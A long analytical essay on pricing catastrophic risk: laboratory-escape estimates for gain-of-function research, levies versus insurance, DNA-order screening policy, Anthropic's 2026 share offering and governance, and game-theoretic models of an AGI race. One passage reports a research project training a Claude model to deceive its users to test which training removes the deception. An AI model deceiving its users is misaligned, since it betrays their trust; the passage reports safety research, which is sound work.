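*Gain-of-Function Research* reports a similar published range of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. (Its summary puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which looks like a mistake, since a 0.01 percent chance of 2 million deaths is only 200 expected deaths.) At $10 million a life, one laboratory would cause between $20 billion and $14 trillion of expected harm a year.

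The high figure combines the worst case for every uncertain factor, so it is probably much too high. The chance of spread is also uncertain, because it is estimated from the behaviour of pandemic influenza, not from laboratory accidents. US laboratories reported 11 infections of all kinds in those seven years, and according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, none was fatal or spread to another person.

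### An estimate 40 million times lower

In January 2015 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory did this kind of research, replied to the critics in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that they had ignored his laboratory's precautions, and concluded that an infection there would spread to someone outside less than once in 33 billion years. Each row of the table shows how much one of his assumptions lowers the risk.

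| Fouchier's assumption | Risk divided by |
|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, and count per worker | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and experienced staff | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated people are less infectious | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Laboratory strains spread less easily among people | 2 |

Together these come to a factor of about 40 million.

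Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every row. None of the reported US infections involved a virus, but they pointed out that zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, which is hardly lower than their original rate. Viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and many accidents go unreported. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary, though they agreed that extra precautions justified some reduction. The original accident rate already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment for many pathogens, so Fouchier was partly counting these twice.

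They thought vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection early. Quarantine also depends on noticing the infection. Even if Fouchier were right about everything else, replacing the first factor of 100 with 8 and dropping the second would shrink the gap from 40 million to about 30,000.

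The most serious fault in his calculation seems to be that he multiplied the precautions together as if they would fail independently. An unnoticed infection would make both the drugs and the quarantine useless. So would an accident in another laboratory that received the virus by mistake and hadn't vaccinated its staff.

Fouchier also argued that a natural pandemic is much more likely than one from a laboratory, since natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That is a reason to fund research that would help prevent them, but it doesn't reduce the added risk from the laboratory. He also offered the reassurance that laboratory strains may behave differently in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby noticed that this undermines the case for the research, because if the strains do behave differently, an escape would be less dangerous but we would also learn less from them about which natural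 viruses to fear.

The US government commissioned a review from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent for the whole United States, and estimated that an escaped natural influenza virus would kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Combining the two ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, a thousandfold range from a single official review.

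### Insurance or a levy

Gryphon described the benefits of the research but did not quantify them, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed instead that each project's budget be required to include the cost of its expected harm, as estimated by an independent assessor. Scientists on the grant committee would still judge whether the work was worth its cost.

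Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a $1 million project has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is one death, so the charge is $10 million and the committee should fund the project only if the results are worth at least $11 million. If a safer method cut the chance to one in a billion, the charge would fall to $100,000. The scientists would have a strong reason to use the safer method even if it cost an extra $1 million.

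Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested that the government increase its life-science budget to match the charges, so that total research would not shrink. Taxpayers would pay the charge in the end, but they already bear the risk, and the policy would still change which projects get funded. A committee with an extra $10 million could pay the charge for one risky project or fund ten safe ones.

They described two ways of setting the price. The first makes laboratories strictly liable for accidents and requires them to buy insurance, because a university could be unable to pay the damages after a pandemic. Insurers would set the premium and have a financial reason to get it right. But they might not want the business, since the market would be small and the risk hard to model, so the government might have to subsidise the modelling. Victims would also need to trace the pandemic to a particular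 project, which would be especially hard if someone had misused published results.

No insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, so they proposed a cap on liability for the whole industry. They thought a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. In the example, the pandemic would do $100 trillion of harm. A $10 billion cap would cut the fair premium from $10 million to $1,000, and the safer method would then save the laboratory only $990 in premiums. As with nuclear power, a cap low enough for insurers to afford removes nearly all the incentive the premium was supposed to provide.

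The second way is a levy. A body commissioned by the state estimates the expected deaths, converts them into money using the value of a statistical life, and charges the laboratory that amount. The money would go to a central authority, most naturally the agencies that would respond to a pandemic. A levy needs no cap, because nobody has promised to pay for the whole catastrophe, and no victim has to prove where the virus came from. It can also cover deliberate misuse, which Gryphon thought at least as serious a risk as accidents.

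Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worried that politics would influence the state's estimates, since the assessors wouldn't lose money by being wrong. They didn't choose between the two schemes. The levy looks better for pandemics, because insurers' main advantage, their financial incentive to estimate risk accurately, is weaker than it seems. An insurer that underprices a once-in-10,000-years accident will probably collect premiums for decades without discovering its mistake.

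### What to charge when experts disagree

Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate implies a charge of $20 billion a year for one laboratory, which would close it. Fouchier's probabilities, even combined with his critics' figures for how many people a pandemic would kill, imply a charge of about $400 to $420,000, which many laboratories could pay.

The assessor could average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose she gives Fouchier's estimate a 99 percent chance of being right and his critics' low estimate a 1 percent chance. The average is then about 20 expected deaths a year, and the charge is $200 million. For the charge to fall to $1 million, she would have to give the critics a chance of only one in 20,000, so a laboratory could stay open only if she were almost certain that its critics were wrong.

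This is the right way to calculate expected harm, but it gives a lot of power to whoever publishes the highest estimate. An assessor would need a way to exclude badly supported estimates, and both sides would dispute the criteria. The best use of the charge may be to compare projects. If two experts disagree a thousandfold about the danger of an escape but agree that one method makes an escape 100 times less likely than another, both would charge 100 times less for the safer method.

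In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke proposed leaving the dispute to the insurance market, with governments allowing the research only if private insurers agreed to cover it. But the insurers' decision might reveal little about the danger. They might refuse because the market was too small to be worth their time, or accept because a cap protected them from most of the loss.

### The US chose a funding ban

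No government appears to have adopted the charge. The United States paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and later relied on special reviews. A policy dated 20 July 2026 now prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent body. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

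If the critics' estimates are right, a ban would have much the same effect as a correctly set levy, because hardly any project could afford the levy. But under the new policy, scientists whose research passes the review pay nothing for the risk that remains, whereas a levy would keep rewarding them for making their work safer. The policy also requires someone to decide which work is "dangerous", and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's wording is too vague.

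### Why screening DNA orders costs the seller

To screen an order, a company compares the requested DNA with sequences from known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, it asks about the purpose and may refuse the order. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning down revenue, and that a competitor that skips screening may win the order.

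Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each unscreened order has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a pandemic that does $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 per order. If screening costs $5 per order and halves the risk, it prevents $50 of expected harm. But a supplier with $200 million of assets can't lose more than that in court, so screening reduces its expected liability by only about a hundredth of a cent per order. An honest customer also gains almost nothing from screening, and will prefer a competitor who charges $5 less.

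A supplier that screens voluntarily for the public's sake also achieves less than the example suggests. A customer it turns away can try another supplier, so how much it protects the public depends on whether the others screen too. Publishing a list of companies that don't screen would be the usual way to shame them, but it would help anyone looking for such a company. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want disclosures to leave bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

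Many suppliers do screen. Their main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has a common procedure based on government guidance, but Gammack calls it largely an honour system. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory, and major American suppliers have endorsed such a law. Like DuPont with CFCs, they have a commercial reason to support it, because their competitors would have to bear the same cost. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists risks of the policy, including regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

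Governments don't need a precise estimate of the danger to justify this rule. In the example, they only have to judge whether screening every order lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic by more than one in 2 million, since any larger reduction is worth the $50 million a year that screening costs. The dispute over gain-of-function research is harder to settle because the surest precaution is to give up the research, and nobody has estimated what that would cost.

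### From guidance to purchasing rules

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its first draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, in November 2009. Its 2023 revision, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, set baseline standards for the industry and best practices for others who handle synthetic DNA. Companies could ignore both documents without penalty.

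The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, April 2024) would require researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that followed its recommended practices. A supplier that didn't screen would then lose these customers.

Suppose the supplier makes $20 profit on each order and must screen either all its orders or none. If federally funded researchers place 40 percent of the orders, refusing to screen costs the supplier an average of $8 profit per order and saves it $5, so it will screen. If they place only 20 percent, refusing costs it $4 and saves it $5, so it will give up those customers.

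In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Until then, suppliers had little certainty about what the government expected. In early October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard would apply from 13 October, but the promised guidance had not appeared.

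*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded life scientists must buy DNA, and machines that make DNA in the laboratory, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but a government standards agency, NIST, will now verify their screening systems and test the suppliers. Suppliers must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution can lose its funding because of one researcher's violation, which gives it a reason to supervise what its staff buy.

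### Buyers outside the rules

The November policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them still has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on its funding.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In mid-November 2026, NTI was urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

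The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening of DNA orders. They argued that AI might remove some of the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. Their support is easy to explain, because DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for the screening. It may still be sensible for suppliers to do this work, since they can check a physical order before they ship it, but AI companies would pay nothing for any risk their own products add.

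Buyers can also order from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers in China and suggests that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could persuade foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty, much as the ozone treaty's trade rules influenced Taiwan. That would work on suppliers with many American customers, but a supplier that sells only in countries without screening rules would lose no sales by not screening.

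## Anthropic's share offering: buyers who were told of an existential risk

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published the registration statement that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In it the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who bought the shares in November therefore had a written warning from the seller, unlike the customers in the worked example. The investors' behaviour looks like a test of whether informed buyers will make a firm pay for a risk of extinction.

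### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned that advanced systems would pose these risks if developers built and ran them without enough safeguards, particularly if people misused or weaponised them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and sold shares in June, had 38 pages of them. OpenAI also filed confidentially for an offering in June, and its chief executive has since signalled a delay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

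Lawyers list risks partly to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so the number of pages spent on a danger doesn't show how seriously the company takes it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi, finds that the document mentions extinction only briefly and that the company plays down the danger. Much of the risk section is about harm to the business. Anthropic wrote, for example, that a serious accident with any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic's sales. Shareholders need to know what they might lose, so harm to bystanders matters in such a document mainly when it costs shareholders money.

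Anthropic also told investors that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's statement that a catastrophic AI accident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. The company's own assets wouldn't cover the difference. If each life is valued at $10 million, about 127,000 deaths would equal the value of all its outstanding shares after their first day of trading.

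A September draft of the document, which Reuters saw before publication, described the returns on safety spending as unclear. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), the Reuters report carried by Business Standard, says Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. Earlier that month, the company had said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that this figure relies on best-effort labels.

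The 6 percent still gives a rough upper limit. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety's share would have been about $330 million, or 3 percent of the quarter's revenue, not counting researchers' pay.

Some of the company's staff personally believe the danger is large. Reuters reported in September that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported on 10 September that another researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

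### How the shares sold

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to thezvi's reading of the accounts, $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $100 on such a note and the shares the lender could claim rise to $300, the company records a loss of $200, although it has paid out nothing. Most of Anthropic's reported loss therefore came from investors valuing the company more highly. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

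By the end of September, Anthropic's revenue for the year had reached $33.2 billion and its net loss $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from revalued financing, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its operating results worsened from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

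In early October, people talked of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion. The company later set a range of $70 to $78 a share, then raised the price to $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including shares still owed to staff and others. Together with a private sale to other technology companies, the offering raised $107.3 billion, the most in history.

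The fall from $2 trillion is poor evidence that the warning frightened anyone. The Nasdaq index lost more than 11 percent between early October and the offering, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes investors worried about an AI bubble and whether spending on data centres would pay off. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, treated rogue AI as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, regulation, higher security costs and a loss of customers' trust, all of which are harms that shareholders would survive.

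The worked example counts everyone's death as a loss of $82 quadrillion. On that basis, Anthropic's expected harm to the living would exceed its first-day value of $1.75 trillion if the company added more than about one in 47,000 to the chance of extinction. Its market value leaves out what customers gain and any lives its models help to save, but even if the total benefit were ten times the market value, the limit would be about one in 4,700. Hubinger's figure is hundreds of times higher, though it covers all AI and not only what Anthropic adds.

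### What a share price can show

An investor who feared extinction would have had little selfish reason to refuse to buy shares, like the customer in the worked example. Suppose, for illustration, that the $107.3 billion raised adds one in a million to the chance of extinction. Someone who bought $10,000 of shares at the offer price supplied about one part in 11 million of that money. Avoiding the added risk to her own life was worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent to her, while her shares had gained $1,700 by the close of trading. The expected harm to everyone combined was about $7,600. But refusing for other people's sake would also have achieved little, because other investors were waiting to buy her shares.

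Selling her shares to buy something safer would not protect her either. thezvi writes that if everyone dies, Anthropic's stock and its bonds "perform identically".

Fear of extinction could still lower the price in one way. Suppose AI has an even chance of succeeding, and that an AI share will be worth $200 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, while a bond pays $100 either way. With no risk of extinction, each is worth $100 on average. Now suppose that one success in five ends in extinction. The share's average payoff drops to $80 and the bond's to only $90, because extinction removes some of the outcomes in which the share would have paid $200. But an investor who simply thought AI less likely to succeed would also pay less for the share, so nobody could tell from the price which belief had lowered it.

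Normally a pessimist can correct a price that is too high by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back after the price falls. But a short seller who is right about extinction will be dead before he can profit from it. He can profit only if other investors come to share his fear early enough for him to spend the money.

The high price is therefore compatible with investors having ignored the warning, read it and thought it exaggerated, or accepted it and bought anyway. The argument that markets leave out extinction risk predicts all three responses. Anthropic's successful offering fits that argument, but the offering would also have succeeded if the risk were zero.

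### What interest rates might reveal

Long-term interest rates may be better evidence of what investors expect from AI than the price of any single share. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if people expected AI either to end humanity or to make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save. Someone who may be dead in ten years would rather spend now, and so would someone who expects to be rich by then. Long-term interest rates would have to rise to persuade people to save.

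In the standard model behind this argument, the interest rate after inflation is

*ρ* + *γg* + *h*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and *γ* is 1, so the rate is 3 percent. If everyone then accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, *h* would be about 1 percent and the rate would rise to about 4 percent. A promise of $1,000 in ten years would fall in value from $744 to about $670.

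Long-term interest rates were low when Halperin and his co-authors wrote, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome in the next few decades. They added that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Critics reply that such a bet, like a short sale, pays only if other people change their minds in time. A believer could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks won't lend an ordinary person enough to affect world interest rates. Fear of AI could also push rates down, because workers who expect to lose their jobs to it may save more, and so may anyone who thinks that only people with investments will prosper afterwards. Rates also move for unrelated reasons, such as government borrowing.

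Even if traders were fully rational, a rise in interest rates wouldn't show whether they expected faster growth or saw a risk of extinction. In the example, an extra percentage point of growth raises rates as much as a 10 percent chance of extinction over the decade.

Interest rates are evidence against the view that investors as a group shared Hubinger's fears, at least when Halperin and his co-authors wrote. But they can't show whether a firm is imposing a risk that is small yet still far too large for the profit it brings. A one in 47,000 chance of extinction over ten years would be enough to outweigh Anthropic's whole market value, but it would raise rates by about 0.0002 percentage points, too little to detect.

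### Whether customers behave differently

Customers bought even more eagerly than investors. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. Usage-based fees grew by $24.2 billion and subscriptions by $6.5 billion. Anthropic's leaders had talked openly about catastrophic risk for years, so many of these customers must have heard of it.

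The company thinks that caution helps it sell. It stresses safety to attract business customers, and it told investors it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. In a funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) quoted Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ, saying that business leaders find Claude reliable and trustworthy. Makan is not an independent source, because ICONIQ had just led the investment in Anthropic.

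Even if he is right, customers may pay only for safety that protects them, like the driver buying brakes. A bank, for example, wants a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and thezvi's explanations include how long one model retained users' data, disappointment with several other models, and a strong new model from OpenAI, but none concerns risk to the public.

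At least one large customer, the US Department of Defense, wanted fewer safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that the department clashed with Anthropic when the company refused to remove restrictions that Anthropic said guarded against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Revenue doesn't show whether customers would pay more for a model that is less dangerous to other people, because it combines every reason people have for buying. A better test would offer customers two equally capable models, with the less dangerous one priced higher. Bartling and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a laboratory market, but the harm there was certain and visible.

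A customer who refused to buy might not reduce Anthropic's output either. According to Gan, the registration statement shows that demand for computing has usually exceeded what the company could supply, and that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. If one customer leaves, Anthropic can sell the capacity to another or use it to train a stronger model. A boycott would cost the company little unless it was large enough to leave capacity unsold.

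### Who can make the company put safety first

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form permits them to accept a large loss for the sake of strangers, which an ordinary company's directors can find hard to justify. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or give up profitable opportunities as a result.

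But the directors are only permitted to do this, not required to. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over whether directors have balanced the competing interests properly. In a listed company, those suing must together own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A group of bystanders could pool their money, buy about 20,600 shares at the first-day price, and sue. They would probably lose, since the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal stake in it. Bystanders without shares can sue over an injury, but they can't sue to make the directors weigh their interests.

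The second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. It elects and can remove four of the seven directors. It can't itself dismiss the chief executive, block a model or set a safety budget. But a board can usually replace a chief executive, so the trustees could in principle keep changing directors until the board did what they wanted.

The seven founders have a separate source of power, a company of their own that controls 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how the company casts those votes. Outside investors therefore can't force the founders to put profit first. But thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also describes the trust as better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

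OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers can fail under financial pressure. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then took him back five days later. Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares had pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's staff and founders also own valuable shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, worth roughly $24 billion at the first-day close. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which considerably weakens their incentive to protect the share price. But a precaution that cut the company's value by 1 percent would still cost Amodei about $48 million of what he plans to keep.

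It is harder to say whether the trust represents future people. The "long-term benefit of humanity" can easily include them, and trustees who took those words seriously would have to consider lives that extinction would prevent. But Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that it is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than people with rights against the trustees. Anthropic's trustees are more like unsupervised guardians than like the agency in Howard's model, because they own nothing on behalf of future people and can't demand compensation for them.

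### Whether a cautious firm lowers the total risk

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger would be greater without it, because less careful companies would build the most powerful systems even if careful ones stayed away. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* sets out the rest of the case, which is that a company at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers, speak to governments with authority and develop practices that its rivals copy.

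Some of the research also seems to need advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Hubinger planned to train a version of Claude to deceive its users, to find out which training methods would remove the deception. A weak model might not deceive well enough for the test to be useful.

If this is right, Anthropic provides an external benefit as well as an external harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the other companies alone would create a 10 percent chance of extinction. Anthropic's research and the example it sets cut this to 9 percent, its own models add 0.3 points, and the competition it creates adds 0.4. The total is 9.7 percent, so Anthropic makes the world safer. If competition adds 0.8 points instead, the total is 10.1 percent, and Anthropic makes the world more dangerous. Shareholders earn the same in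 both cases, so they have no financial reason to find out which is true.

Critics doubt both the size of the benefit and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, summarises the charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety policy over time and develops advanced AI mainly for commercial and strategic reasons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, observes that each weakening came at a higher valuation. But Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have come at a higher valuation, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. It is more telling that the original policy already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

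Anthropic has sometimes accepted a commercial cost, as in June 2026, when it suspended access to two of its most advanced models for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. Yet thezvi reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

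The offering makes that promise easier to keep by giving Anthropic more cash. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales brought in about $105 billion more. It owes about $70 billion for computing and infrastructure within twelve months, so it could pay that bill even if it sold nothing for a year. But its commitments total about $895 billion, and thezvi quotes a report that most of its cloud contracts can't be cancelled. A long delay would leave Anthropic paying for computers that earned much less than planned.

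## Rival AI firms: why one firm's caution may not lower the risk

In the worked example, only one firm made the dangerous product, so closing the firm removed the whole risk. Anthropic has rivals. When a firm with rivals holds back, it still loses its profit, but much of the danger may remain because a competitor builds the same thing.

Competition also makes the owners' fear for their own lives less likely to stop them. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, each of the million owners faced $10,000 of expected harm for $3,000 of profit and wanted to stop. Suppose a rival would take over most of the business, so their withdrawal would lower the total risk by only a fifth. Stopping would then save each owner $2,000 of expected harm but cost her $3,000 of profit, so the owners would carry on. They would stop only if their withdrawal removed more than 30 percent of the risk.

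### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

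A made-up case, much simpler than their model, shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive, and the first firm to build it wins $100 billion while the others get nothing. Each firm has 70,000 owners, who value their own lives at $10 million each, or $700 billion in total, and care about nobody else. If a careful firm wins, its AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A fast firm moves resources from safety to speed, which makes it 1.5 times as fast but raises that chance to 13 percent. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' combined speed.

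The table shows what a firm's owners can expect from each choice, in billions of dollars.

| Number of firms | What the others do | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | careful | −25.0 | −30.4 |
| 2 | fast | −46.6 | −47.5 |
| 4 | careful | −47.5 | −48.0 |
| 4 | fast | −70.8 | −69.3 |
| 10 | careful | −61.0 | −60.6 |
| 10 | fast | −83.3 | −82.3 |

All the figures are negative because the owners may die whichever firm wins. With two firms, each does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. With four, each does best by copying the others. With ten, each does better by going fast, whatever the others do, even though all ten would be about $21 billion better off if everyone were careful.

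In a two-firm race, going fast raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. In a ten-firm race, it raises the chance from 10 to about 14 percent, a much larger proportional gain. A firm in the larger race will also probably lose, so its caution does little to reduce the danger its owners face.

After subtracting the expected cost of its owners' deaths, winning is worth $20 billion to a careful firm but minus $4 billion to a fast one. The ten firms are therefore racing for a prize with negative value. Quitting would be even worse for a firm, because it would face the same 13 percent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $91 billion, with no chance of the prize. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

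Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a critical number of firms below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When the number of firms is below the critical level, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while moving faster, but above that level they make it more dangerous.

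These results depend on a large prize for coming first and on speed and safety competing for the same resources. In the example, cutting the prize to $50 billion would make caution the better choice for all ten firms. The trade-off would be weaker if safety work attracted customers, as Anthropic says it does. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competition can also delay deployment, when each firm waits to learn from its rivals' experiments.

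According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model implies that if one firm makes a believable commitment to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too. That requires rivals to respond to small changes in the race. In the ten-firm example, where firms can choose only between careful and fast, one firm's commitment would not slow the other nine, because they would still do better by going fast.

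### Why a shared loss may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a more pessimistic result, first for two players and then, he argues, for any number. The players could be firms or states. Whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe, and the first player gets most of its value *V* while the second gets a share *S*. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

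First: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe would harm both players equally, so its severity doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first or second. Going first is better whenever *V* is larger than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, the second player gets nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each player $700 billion. A player would rather go first once AGI is worth more than about $11 billion, but it would expect to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than about $89 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect a loss. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would grow, because the lower figure would stay at $11 billion while the upper one would rise to $167 billion.

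Tan contrasts his AGI race, in which holding back protects nobody, with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason for both sides to hold back.

That conclusion depends on timing. The formulas give both players the same chance of catastrophe, as if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. But Tan also assumes that more research time makes AGI safer. Suppose the rival needs another year, by which time the chance of catastrophe has fallen from 10 to 8 percent. If AGI is worth $20 billion, a player who deploys now can expect to lose $62 billion, while one who waits and comes second can expect to lose $56 billion. Waiting is then better, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan accepts part of this. He thinks a leader who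 can verify that its rival is far behind will stop to work on safety, but that a player about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

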